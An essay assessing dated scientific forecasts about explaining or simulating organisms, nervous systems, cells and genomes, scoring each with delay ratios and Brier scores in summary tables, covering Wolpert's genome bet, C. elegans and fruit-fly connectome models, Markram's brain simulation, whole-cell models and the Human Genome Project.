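In 2009 the developmental biologist Lewis Wolpert bet Rupert Sheldrake, a former Cambridge biologist, a case of port that by 1 May 2029 scientists would be able to use the genome of a fertilized egg from at least one animal or plant to predict "all the details of the organism that develops from it, including any abnormalities" (*What can DNA tell us?*, Edge, 2009). If the result is not obvious, they will ask the Royal Society to adjudicate. Wolpert thought that a genome would eventually be enough to predict an organism,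 while Sheldrake believes that "morphic fields" outside the genes also shape development, an idea that few other biologists accept.

With less than two and a half years left, nobody is close to doing this for any species. Wolpert died in 2021. His best hope was probably the roundworm *C. elegans*, also the subject of a dated prediction by David Dalrymple, because its cells divide in almost exactly the same pattern in every individual. But genetically identical worms raised in the same dish still differ, for example in how long they live, and no method that starts from the genome alone can predict those differences.

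Wolpert therefore agreed to much stricter terms than his own view required. He would still lose if biologists had a mechanistic account of how an egg becomes a worm that let them predict the effect of each mutation. Sheldrake will probably win because "all the details" was too much to promise, and his win would not be evidence for morphic fields.

### Simon and Newell on psychology

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 39 years later, so the forecast has a delay ratio of 3.9. Simon and Newell also predicted that within ten years "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

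The second half of that sentence is the best argument that the forecast partly came true. By 1968 many psychologists who studied memory and thinking described the mind as something that stores, retrieves and transforms information. Ulric Neisser's textbook *Cognitive Psychology* (1967) compared the psychologist's task to working out how a computer had been programmed. Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's influential account of memory (1968) separated fixed structures from control processes, much as an engineer separates hardware from software. Some theories were actual programs, including one Newell and Simon had written to solve logic puzzles. They compared its steps with what people said while solving the same puzzles.

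But Simon and Newell's forecast covered "most theories in psychology", and in 1968 most psychologists worked on subjects such as animal learning, personality, child development and social behaviour, where theories were seldom programs or statements about programs. Some of the best evidence against the forecast comes from Newell himself. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), he complained that his colleagues kept testing one pair of opposites after another, such as whether people search their memory serially or in parallel, and urged them to build complete models of how people perform a task. He would have had little reason to urge this if most theories had already taken that form.

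The forecast failed as written. Whether it has since come true is still unsettled, because many theories in social and clinical psychology are still just verbal claims about what affects what. A lenient judge could say it has partly come true in research on memory and problem-solving. Even if it had fully come true, that would have shown only what form theories took, not whether they were correct.

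### Score sheet

The table shows the status of each forecast as of December 2026. "Implied" means that the probability comes from the equal stakes of a bet, because the forecaster never stated one.

| Who and when | What they predicted | Date named | Confidence | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | Most psychological theories will be programs or statements about programs | 1968 | Not stated | Failed; partly true of memory and problem-solving | At least 6.8 |
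| Crick, 1996 | Scientists will find the neural correlates of consciousness | 2000 | Not stated | Failed; still open | At least 7.5 |
| Koch, 1998 | The correlate will be a small set of neurons with a few intrinsic properties | 2023 | At least 50% (implied) | Koch conceded; still open | At least 1.1 |
| GeneSweep bettors, 2000–2003 | The number of protein-coding genes in the human genome | 2003 | Not stated | Average guess about 2.5 times the count | None, since they bet on a number |
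| Wolpert, 2009 | A genome will be enough to predict every detail of one organism | 2029 | At least 50% (implied) | Not yet due; very likely to fail | None yet |
| Koch, 2023 | Scientists will find the neural correlates of consciousness | 2048 | At least 50% (implied) | Not yet due | None yet |

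## Deadlines for explaining or simulating a nervous system

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a nearly complete map of the connections between them since 1986, so its nervous system ought to be the easiest to explain. But neuroscientists still have no agreed account of how the network produces the worm's behaviour, and nobody has built a computer simulation that behaves like the whole animal.

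John White produced the map in the research group of Sydney Brenner, who in a 1963 letter had urged biologists to turn to development and the nervous system. According to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025), the map combined data from five worms and had a large gap in the ventral cord, a bundle of nerves along the worm's belly. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) criticizes earlier attempts to complete the map for assuming without justification that several neurons were representative of others.

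Modellers started with the worm's crawling in 1991. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University built a simulated worm that responded to virtual pokes on the head but did little else. The team knew which neurons were connected but not their electrical properties, so they used machine learning to find values that made the simulated worm react like a real one, though these may differ from the real worm's values.

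### What the wiring map leaves out

A connectome includes the number of synapses between neurons, but it doesn't reliably show whether a signal excites or inhibits the neuron that receives it, how strong or fast the signal is, or how the connection changes as the animal learns. It also omits signals that bypass synapses, such as those carried by neuropeptides, which are small molecules that one neuron releases into the surrounding fluid and another detects some distance away.

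In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They engineered worms whose neurons switch on under a beam of light and glow when active. They held 113 of these worms still, switched on one neuron every 30 seconds, and recorded how the others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs (6%), activating the first neuron had a reliable effect on the second.

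They then tried to predict these responses with a simulation based on the connectome. Pairs with stronger predicted responses tended to respond more strongly. But over all pairs, the simulation's predictions of response size were worse than guessing the average every time. Randi and colleagues next fitted the strength and sign of each connection to the measurements, without adding new connections. The fit improved but was still poor.

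Part of the reason is that some signals don't use the wiring. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it, but all three responded strongly. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, the responses shrank or disappeared. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, and they think there are more. Some of the mismatch could come from wrong assumptions in the simulation, for example about how quickly neurons react.

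The atlas was better than the connectome at predicting which neurons would be active together without stimulation. It is still far from an explanation, because it records what happens when one neuron fires, and explaining how a worm decides to turn would have to include what neurons do in combination. The engineered worms also moved at a fifth of the normal speed or less, so their nervous systems may not work quite like those of ordinary worms.

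### Dalrymple and OpenWorm

In 2011 Jeff Kaufman asked on the online forum LessWrong why nobody had yet managed to "upload" a worm, even though its wiring map had been available for 25 years. Two people who were trying to do this replied to the post, *Whole Brain Emulation: Looking at Progress on C. elegans*.

David Dalrymple, then at MIT, already knew that a connectome was not enough, and compared it to a circuit diagram with every component erased except the wires. He planned to use light to perturb individual neurons thousands of times and record the effects, which is close to what Randi and colleagues did twelve years later. He expected to finish in two or three years, and wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020.

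When a reader asked for something more precise, Dalrymple gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by 8 June 2014, and a 99.8% chance that one would exist by 1 January 2020. No such simulation existed by either date. The forecasts' Brier scores are 0.58 and 0.996, where 1 is the worst possible score.

Dalrymple divided the remaining 0.2% into 0.04% for some event that disrupted neuroscience or civilization and 0.16% for the worm being so hard that it took eight years. He accepted that he was probably committing the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, but said that being aware of it did not make it go away.

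Another reader gave a 90% chance that nobody would have emulated the worm by 2015, and so scored 0.01. This reader argued only that new PhD students are usually far too optimistic, so Dalrymple would probably graduate after five or six years with something well short of the original goal. Dalrymple knew much more about the problem, but the reader's simple reference-class argument led to a much better forecast.

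Dalrymple didn't define "complete" or "functional", and said his own test was whether the result felt satisfying to him. A reader asked to bet at his odds, but there is no sign that they agreed on a bet, so he never had to settle terms with an opponent the way Koch did with Chalmers. The vagueness doesn't matter here, because he stopped work on the project in 2012 and nobody else has come close enough to raise a dispute over whether the prediction came true. *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021) quotes him as saying that $1 million in seed funding would have kept the project going. Lack of funding may explain why his project ended, but he had predicted that a simulation would exist, whoever built it.

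The other reply came from Stephen Larson, who coordinated OpenWorm, a volunteer project to build a full, open-source simulation of the worm. The project grew out of a New Year's resolution that the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted on 1 January 2010. OpenWorm's stated goal had no date, so we can't score it. In 2015 Larson told CNN that the project was "only 20 to 30 percent" of the way there. That estimate was itself a forecast, since it depended on how much work remained. At that rate, a project that began in 2011 would have finished between 2024 and 2031. But Asterisk reports that OpenWorm made no substantial progress in the following decade because it lacked data from living neurons.

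Even Kaufman, who thought emulating a human brain was probably hundreds of years away, was too optimistic about the worm. He allowed only ten more years for it in the rough calculation behind that estimate.

### What newer worm models can do

Recent models reproduce parts of what the worm does. One of the most detailed is BAAIWorm, which connects simulated neurons to a simulated body in a three-dimensional environment. The review *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour, not of the whole nervous system. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models a core group of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards, and compares their simulated responses with those Randi and colleagues measured.

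*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) presents a model that predicts a worm's movement from recordings of its neurons, including recordings not used to train the model. Each experiment captures only some of the neurons, which makes it hard to learn a model of all of them together, so the researchers treated each neuron's activity as depending only on what the worm was doing. This works well for prediction, but it leaves out how the neurons affect one another, which a mechanistic explanation has to describe.

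Asterisk's article argues that better microscopes and machine learning finally make a complete simulation possible if researchers collect data from thousands of worms, but it gives no date.

### Markram's ten years

On 22 July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that he was going to simulate a human brain. "We can do it within 10 years", he said, and if it worked, he would send a hologram to talk to the audience. According to *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019), an article in The Atlantic, he wanted the simulation to include individual neurons, their electrical activity and the genes switching on and off inside them.

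Other neuroscientists expected much slower progress. Torsten Wiesel, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1981 for work on vision, said in 1998 that scientists "need at least a century, maybe even a millennium" to understand the brain. His interviewer recalled the remark in 2013, in Scientific American's *Do Big New Brain Projects Make Sense*, after the European Union announced more than $1 billion for Markram's Human Brain Project. The same article quotes the brain researcher Haim Sompolinsky on the idea of reverse-engineering the human brain in ten years: "This is a fantasy. Nothing will come close to it in a decade."

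Sompolinsky was right. In 2014 almost 800 neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission, in which they called the project "not a well conceived or implemented project". A mediation committee agreed the next year and said the project should concentrate on fewer activities. Also in 2015, Markram's related Blue Brain Project released a simulation of a piece of rat cortex with about 30,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 2.9 million times as many. Critics said the simulation had taken a lot of work and revealed nothing new.

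The Human Brain Project then shifted to providing databases, search tools and software that other scientists could use to build their own models. It had not simulated a human brain when its funding ended in 2023. Markram told The Atlantic in 2019 that "political resistance (non-scientific)" had slowed the work, and he did not give a new date. He also said he had only ever meant the simulation to let scientists test their ideas without experimenting on animals.

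The forecast still fails under more generous readings. Even without the talking hologram, nobody has built the detailed copy. If we count from 2013, when the funding arrived, the simulation was due in 2023 and the delay ratio is at least 1.3 instead of 1.7. The most generous reading would count only the number of neurons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, note that large computer clusters have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with much simplified neurons. They see the shortage of data about real brains as a more fundamental problem than hardware.

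The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay raised a different objection, that a successful simulation might not teach us much. We already have a brain in a skull, and having another in a computer wouldn't explain it. Markram meant his simulation to help scientists work out how the brain functions, but Lindsay suspected they would need to know most of that before they could build it. The simulated game chip had the same limitation.

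Wiesel's forecast has held up for 28 years, but this is weak evidence that he was a good forecaster. Only an unexpectedly early success could have proved him wrong so far, and no one can check the full century until 2098. He was also talking about understanding, while Markram promised a simulation, so Wiesel could still have been right if Markram had succeeded.

### Flies and a piece of mouse brain

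The best results so far come from fruit flies. In 2024 a consortium published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. Software traced the neurons in electron microscope images, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes, according to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map to build a working model the same year, with few assumptions. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's proboscis fired, as they do in a real fly. The model also predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on live flies confirmed most of its predictions.

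A second model from 2024 needed more fitting. Researchers at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia and the University of Tübingen started with the wiring of the fly's visual system and guessed that its job was to detect motion. They then trained the unknown properties of the neurons until the network could follow moving objects in videos. China Science Daily (2026) reports that the activity the model predicted for individual neurons matched recordings from real flies.

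A connectome of a male fly followed in September 2026. It covers the nerve cord as well as the brain, so researchers can follow signals to the neurons that move the legs. It contains about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). Programmers soon posted videos of the virtual fly playing video games. Mineault looked at the demos whose source code he could find and concluded that most did not really run from the senses through the brain to movement. For example, the fly that played *Beat Saber* had trained on a single track and hardly used what it saw.

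Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran a stricter test. They used a connectome of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, with the settings of Shiu's model and no training. They chose 15 pathways whose role biologists already knew and wrote down the pass criteria before each test. Seven pathways passed, including those for tasting sugar and detecting an approaching object.

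Minnick and colleagues also put the network in a simulated body and let it search for the source of an odour. It reached 95% of the sources, compared with 18% when they shuffled which neurons were connected and 2% when they replayed the same leg movements with the senses switched off. The specific wiring clearly matters for steering. The test is less informative about walking, because the researchers wrote the rule that turns motor neuron activity into steps.

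The failures show what else an explanation would need. In the simulation, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump couldn't activate the motor neuron for the jump, because the map leaves out an electrical connection between the two. When the researchers added one by hand, the pathway worked. A smell activated 68% of the cells in one of the simulated fly's learning centres, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. Cutting the output of one class of neuron to 15% of its original strength brought the response close to the normal range, but the researchers could choose that number only because they already knew the correct answer. When they activated a neuron that makes a real fly turn one way, the simulated fly turned the other way.

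The Janelia group has since extended its own approach to include walking. At a conference in November 2026, it presented a digital fly in which each of 96 leg muscles is linked to the neurons that contract it. When the researchers prompted the fly to turn left or right, simulated neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord became active in patterns like those in live flies. Activating the same neurons while the digital fly was walking made it turn.

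Lifelike movement can be misleading, though. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between them. The result walked like a real fly, even though worms have no legs. If enough of a model is trained, its behaviour is very weak evidence of whether the biological part is right. Minnick and colleagues avoided this problem by training nothing. The 2024 visual model's predictions matched recordings from individual neurons, which makes it more convincing than its skill at following objects alone would.

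Researchers have mapped much less of the mouse brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a wiring diagram of a small part of the visual cortex and data on the activity of its neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping now costs about $100 per neuron in young zebrafish, down from $16,500 for the original worm. Even at that price, mapping a whole mouse brain of some 70 million neurons would cost about $7 billion, and mouse neurons are harder to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect researchers' ability to record from single neurons to lag behind their ability to map them. Forecasters who think a connectome provides most of an explanation will therefore tend to predict the full explanation too early.

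| Work | Which of the five achievements it reaches |
|---|---|
| Worm connectome, 1986 | Parts and most of the wiring |
| Worm signal atlas, 2023 | Some prediction of neural activity, including the effect of activating one neuron |
| Fly connectomes, 2024 and 2026 | Parts and wiring |
| Shiu's fly model, 2024 | Prediction for feeding and grooming, and a partial explanation that survived experiments on live flies |
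| Fly visual model, 2024 | Prediction of neural activity |
| Minnick and colleagues' fly, 2026 | Prediction for seven of 15 pathways, and a partial explanation of how a fly steers towards a smell |
| Janelia's walking fly, 2026 | Prediction of some neural activity, and control of the simulated fly only |
| Rat cortex simulation, 2015 | An approximate working copy of a small piece, with no clear gain in explanation |
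| Mouse visual cortex, 2025 | Parts and wiring of a small piece |

Biologists can also control real flies to some extent. For example, they can make a fly walk backwards by activating particular neurons. They learned how to do this through experiments on live flies, without needing a complete map or a simulation.

### What neuroscientists expect now

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on how brains physically store memories, and the other 279 came from the 2022–2024 programmes of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Most of the questions were about memory, but others were about when there would first be a whole-brain emulation of a worm, of a mouse and of a human. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's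 internal causal structure so closely that nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour.

Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that this would have happened. The medians were:

| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These answers are more useful than the single median years in the Japanese surveys, because they show how uncertain the typical respondent was. But they are rough, since respondents had to choose from eleven years or "Never", with no option between 2095 and 2125. Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference group replied, and about a quarter of those didn't finish. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, however, so it probably didn't attract an unusual number of emulation enthusiasts. Some respondents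 commented that they were unsure what "emulation" meant, and at least one called an answer "wild speculation".

If the median respondent is right about both the worm and humans, Dalrymple's worm forecast for 2014 and Markram's human forecast will each have a delay ratio of about 11. The respondents may also be too confident about the worm. They were 90% sure that someone would emulate it by 2055, though modellers had been trying for more than thirty years and still couldn't simulate most of what it does.

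The medians are for when neuroscientists expect a working copy of each brain, which isn't the same as an explanation of how it works. An emulation would allow experiments that are impossible on a living animal, but researchers might also explain many behaviours without a complete copy.

### Score sheet

The delay ratios count whole years up to December 2026.

| Who and when | What they predicted | Date named | Confidence | Outcome | Delay ratio |
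|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiesel, 1998 | Understanding the brain will take at least a century | 2098 or later | Not stated | Not yet due; right so far | None yet |
| Markram, 2009 | A detailed computer simulation of a human brain | 2019 | Not stated | Failed; still open | At least 1.7 |
| OpenWorm, 2011 | A full simulation of the worm | None | Not stated | Still open | None, since it named no date |
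| Dalrymple, 2011 | A complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system | June 2014 | 76% | Failed; still open; Brier score 0.58 | At least 5 |
| Dalrymple, 2011 | The same | January 2020 | 99.8% | Failed; still open; Brier score 0.996 | At least 1.7 |
| LessWrong reader, 2011 | Nobody will have emulated the worm | 2015 | 90% | Correct; Brier score 0.01 | None, since the forecast was that it would not happen |
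| Kaufman, 2011 | Emulating a human brain will probably take hundreds of years | None | "Probably" | Still open | None, since he named no date |
| Sompolinsky, 2013 | Nothing will come close to a reverse-engineered human brain | 2023 | Not stated | Correct | None, since the forecast was that it would not happen |
| Median neuroscientist, 2024 | An emulation of a worm | 2045 | 50% | Not yet due | None yet |
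| Median neuroscientist, 2024 | An emulation of a mouse | 2065 | 50% | Not yet due | None yet |
| Median neuroscientist, 2024 | An emulation of a human | 2125 | 50% | Not yet due | None yet |

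## Deadlines for explaining a cell or a genome

In a 1963 letter to Max Perutz, who ran the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, Sydney Brenner urged biologists to turn to development and the nervous system. He also wrote that molecular biologists had already solved almost all of their "classical" problems or would do so within ten years, a forecast that largely came true. The quotation site Today in Science History reproduces the passage.

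### The classical problems

Brenner didn't list the problems, but the genetic code was certainly one of them. Cells build proteins by reading a copy of a gene three letters at a time, and each of the 64 possible triplets either specifies an amino acid or marks the end of the protein. When Crick (1963) lectured on the code in Stockholm in December 1962, biochemists knew roughly which letters were in many of the triplets, but seldom their order. They finished working out what each triplet specifies in 1966, which gives this part of the forecast a delay ratio of 0.3.

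Work on how bacteria switch genes on and off also went well. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod proposed that a molecule sits on the DNA of *E. coli* and blocks the genes for digesting the sugar lactose until lactose is available. Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated this molecule, a protein, in 1966. By 1973 biologists understood the mechanism well enough to explain what happens if a mutation breaks the protein or the stretch of DNA where it binds.

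Brenner also expected an influx of biochemists to clear up "all the chemical details of replication and transcription", the copying of DNA into new DNA and into RNA. He gave no separate date for this, but if he meant 1973, he was wrong. Crick (1973) wrote in *Project K*, a proposal he had first circulated in 1967, that biologists understood these processes "in outline" and knew only a little about how cells control them. He still listed how DNA unwinds as an open question. In 1977, biologists were surprised to discover that animal genes come in pieces, which the cell joins after copying them.

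When Brenner made his forecast, it was already fairly clear how to solve the main problem. He had helped to show in 1961 that the genetic code uses triplets, and biochemists had just learned to read them by adding artificial RNA to the contents of broken cells and seeing what protein was made. Much work remained, but it would clearly be finished when the meaning of every triplet was known.

### "The complete solution of *E. coli*"

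In *Project K*, Crick set no deadline, but he wanted biologists to concentrate on a single bacterium, probably *E. coli*, until they had explained it completely. A central laboratory would grow the cells in bulk, collect mutants of every gene and study the "design" of the cell. He would consider the explanation complete when anything still unexplained seemed easy to explain through further experiments, using established facts and ideas.

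Crick misjudged which part would be hard. He thought it unlikely that anyone would determine the sequence and structure of every protein in the cell. The *E. coli* genome sequence, published in 1997, revealed almost all the protein sequences, and software can now predict most of the structures. But biologists still don't know what many of the proteins do. *From the Sequence to Cell Modeling* (Mori, 2004) estimated that about 2,000 of the 4,400 genes had never been studied experimentally. *The y-ome defines the 35% of Escherichia coli genes* (Ghatak, King and colleagues, 2019) found that 1,600 of 4,623 genes still lacked experimental evidence of function. *Revisiting the y-ome of Escherichia coli* (Moore, Caspi and colleagues, 2024) again put the poorly characterized share at about 35%.

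These counts use different criteria, so they are a rough guide to the pace of discovery. The share also doesn't measure how far biologists are from Crick's goal, since he was willing to leave some details unknown. Ghatak and colleagues found that the unexplained genes tend to be less active than others, but they note that experiments often link such genes to what the cell does.

In 2002 about 100 laboratories formed the International E. coli Alliance to build a computer model of the whole bacterium. Barry Wanner, one of its leaders, told Harvey Black of The Scientist that after 60 years of research "we still can't put it together". Mori's account of the alliance's mission gives no date for the model, but some members were more specific. Zimmer (2005) reported in The New York Times that Wanner and colleagues in Japan hoped to produce a stripped-down *E. coli* with around 1,000 genes within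 two years. Michael Ellison of the University of Alberta then planned to build a virtual twin that tracked every molecule, and thought computers would be powerful enough "within 5 or 10 years".

Nobody built the small *E. coli* on time. Strains that other groups made over the next decade still had about 60% of the original genome, and *Experimental Challenges for Reduced Genomes* (2019) describes the bacterium's essential genetic requirements as still unclear. Ellison's forecast about computers is hard to score because there was no 1,000-gene cell for them to simulate. In 2008 Purdue University announced that Wanner's team had built EcoliHub, an online resource of existing information about the bacterium. The Human Brain Project also ended up providing databases and tools after promising a simulation.

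### How a whole-cell model works

The first computer model to include every known gene of a living organism came out in 2012 and simulated the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*. It has 525 genes and is about half a micrometre across, compared with two micrometres for *E. coli*, according to American Scientist's *Imitation of Life*. Crick had considered organisms of this kind for Project K and rejected them because they are difficult to handle, but for a modeller that mattered less than having fewer parts.

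Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues at Stanford built the model in roughly this way:

1. They collected what biologists knew about the cell from more than 900 publications, including which genes it has, which reactions its enzymes carry out and how fast. This gave them more than 1,900 parameters, many of them from other bacteria.
2. They divided the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA, making proteins and breaking down food, and wrote a separate submodel for each. The submodels use different mathematics. Metabolism, for example, is a problem of finding the best use of the available nutrients, while the binding of a protein to DNA is partly a matter of chance.
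3. For each simulated second, every submodel starts from the same description of the cell, such as how many copies of each molecule it contains, and calculates what its own process would change.
4. The program combines the changes, updates the description and moves on to the next second, until the cell divides.

The model correctly predicted whether the cell could survive the loss of a given gene 79% of the time. By one experimental estimate, about 370 of the bacterium's 476 protein-coding genes are essential, so calling every gene essential would have been right about 78% of the time. Unlike that guess, the model identified some of the genes that the cell can do without.

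The model's wrong predictions were useful too. In 2013 the Stanford group measured how fast several mutants grew and found that some of the predictions were wrong. They worked out which enzyme speeds would have to be different to explain the errors, then confirmed some of the new values in the laboratory. A model that merely fitted the data would not have shown them which enzyme to examine. But *Multi-scale models of whole cells* (2023) reports that fewer than 30% of the model's parameters were derived from experimental measurements.

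The same review describes the Stanford group's 2020 model of *E. coli*, whose parameters all come from measurements. It has more than 10,000 equations and covers 1,214 genes, which is over 40% of the well-understood genes and about a quarter of the total. When the group combined the published measurements, they found them inconsistent with one another. For example, the cell's protein-making machinery, as described in the literature, could not have worked fast enough for the cell to double as quickly as it does. After the group corrected such problems, the model correctly predicted how long some proteins last. The project's SimTK page lists a goal of including every annotated gene but gives no date for reaching it.

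### The minimal cell

Another way to make a cell easier to explain is to remove everything it doesn't need. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute described JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with a synthetic genome of 473 genes. They had started from a relative of *M. genitalium*, disrupted its genes to see which it could live without, and left those out. Discover's *Minimal Cell Reveals How Little We Know About Fundamental Genetics* reports that 31% of the remaining genes had unknown functions. Nearly all of these 149 genes were necessary for the cell to live or to grow at a normal rate.

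JCVI later counted 92 genes with no known function among the 493 in JCVI-syn3A, a slightly larger version of the minimal cell JCVI-syn3.0. In *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 15% of the original minimal cell was unexplained. They compared the sequences and predicted shapes of 56 entirely unexplained proteins with those of known proteins, which suggested a function for about a quarter of the 56. One resembles proteins that carry sugars across the cell membrane. These predictions still need laboratory testing.

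Ten years after building the simplest cell they could, biologists still don't know why it needs dozens of its parts, but they can now simulate its whole cell cycle. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) modelled JCVI-syn3A in three dimensions as it copied its DNA, grew and divided. According to JCVI's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026), a 105-minute cell cycle took six days to compute, and the simulated cells divided on average within two minutes of the time real cells take.

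The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used experiments on the real cell to guide the simulation as well as to test it. For example, they used microscope images to constrain its growth. The genes of unknown function are a bigger problem, because the model can include the proteins they make but not what those proteins do. If someone deleted an essential gene of this kind from the simulated cell, the cell would presumably keep dividing, while the real cell would die. The model therefore fails a basic test of an explanation, even though it predicts an undisturbed cell very well. It is much more informative about processes that biologists understand, such as metabolism, because researchers can change one process and follow the effects on the others.

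In July 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota announced a cell built from individually purified parts. Nautilus' *Synthetic Cells to Sell Synthetic Biology* (2026) reports that the cell has 36 enzymes and a genome of 90,000 letters. Its makers chose every part, so it has no genes of unknown function, but it is debatable whether the cell is alive.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a 15-year plan and announced in April 2003 that it had finished, two years early. The sequence was still missing about 8% of the genome, which other researchers filled in by 2022. The delay ratio is 0.9 for the sequence the project set out to deliver and 2.1 for the complete genome. Sequencing was well suited to a deadline because laboratories could divide up the work, count the DNA letters they had read, and buy faster machines.

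Forecasts of what the genome sequence would explain were less accurate. When University of Wisconsin–Madison scientists sequenced *E. coli*, the university told the public that decoding the human genome would let scientists start to work out how genes contribute to every disease, which would bring better treatments "and even cures". The university didn't say when this would happen, but Francis Collins, who led the American part of the Human Genome Project, gave dates for his forecasts.

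Collins said at a news conference in June 2000 that genetic diagnosis of diseases would take ten years and that treatments would start to appear perhaps five years after that, according to a 2010 New York Times article by Nicholas Wade. In another 15 or 20 years, he said, there would be "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine". In 2001 Collins and the geneticist Victor McKusick made a narrower prediction in the medical journal JAMA. They expected that by 2010 people could take predictive genetic tests for up to a dozen common conditions and reduce their risk where an intervention existed.

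The prediction about tests came true early, with companies selling tests for more than a dozen common conditions by the end of 2007, a delay ratio of about 0.7. But the tests were poor. In 2010 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office sent DNA from the same people to four companies and got conflicting results. For example, the companies told one man that his risk of prostate cancer was below average, average and above average. The second half of the prediction was only partly right, because the best examples of people acting on a genetic test involved rare, powerful mutations that geneticists had found before the project finished.

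Genetic diagnosis of common diseases had not arrived by 2010. Wade described a study led by Nina Paynter, which found that 101 genetic variants linked to heart disease did not help to predict it in 19,000 women. Asking about family history worked better. Geneticists have since built better risk scores from many more variants, but for most common diseases these only raise or lower a person's estimated risk. The forecast is therefore still unmet if "diagnosis" means telling who has a disease or will get it.

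Collins did better on treatments. In 2003 researchers found that some families with very high cholesterol had mutations in a gene called *PCSK9*. Its protein destroys the receptors that remove cholesterol from the blood, and people with a broken copy of the gene had unusually low cholesterol. The first drugs that block the protein went on sale in 2015, when Collins expected treatments to start appearing. These drugs were also a mechanistic success, since researchers knew which part to change and what would happen. The promised transformation is harder to score because it's unclear whether "another 15 or 20 years" ran from 2000, in which case it has not happened on time, or from 2015, in which case it isn't due until the 2030s.

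Collins reviewed the decade himself in *Has the revolution arrived?*, published in Nature in 2010, and admitted that the project had not yet directly affected the health care of most people. He also appealed to what he called the First Law of Technology, that people overestimate the short-term effects of new technologies and underestimate the long-term ones. This may be true, but it can be used to excuse any missed deadline. Craig Venter, who had led the rival private effort to sequence the genome, was harsher, telling Der Spiegel that year that the medical benefits so far were close to zero.

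One reason for the delay is that geneticists can locate a variant without knowing what it does. In 2007 they linked common variants in a gene called *FTO* to higher body weight. In 2015 Melina Claussnitzer and colleagues presented evidence that the variants act on two other genes, some distance away, which influence whether fat cells store energy or burn it. That took eight years for one of the best-known links, and geneticists have found many thousands of others.

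### Virtual cells that learn from data

Many of the newest cell models are neural networks trained on measurements from millions of cells, rather than built from known reactions. They are used to predict how a cell will respond to a drug or to the loss of a gene. *How to build the virtual cell with artificial intelligence* (Bunne, Roohani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research programme for building them but gives no completion date. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, one of the programme's main backers, committed in 2016 to helping scientists cure, prevent or manage all diseases by the end of the century. That is a forecast of control over disease, which could be achieved without anyone explaining how a cell works.

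The contests that measure progress mostly reward prediction too. In 2025 the Arc Institute in California launched a yearly Virtual Cell Challenge, in which teams predict how silencing a gene changes the activity of all the others in human stem cells. This is harder than predicting an undisturbed cell, and it is part of what a mechanistic explanation has to do, but a team can win without explaining why any gene has the effect it does. In the same year Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that seven deep-learning models did no better than very simple methods, such as adding up the effects of two separate gene changes to predict their combined effect.

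Some researchers hope to extract mechanisms from such models once the predictions are good enough. They would then have to explain a large neural network to explain the cell, although experiments on a network are much faster and cheaper than experiments on a cell.

### Score sheet

The delay ratios count whole years, up to December 2026 for open cases unless the table gives another year.

| Who and when | What they predicted | Date named | Confidence | Outcome | Delay ratio |
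|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brenner, 1963 | Nearly all the classical problems of molecular biology will be solved | 1973 | Not stated | Largely correct, though many chemical details were missing | 0.3 for the genetic code |
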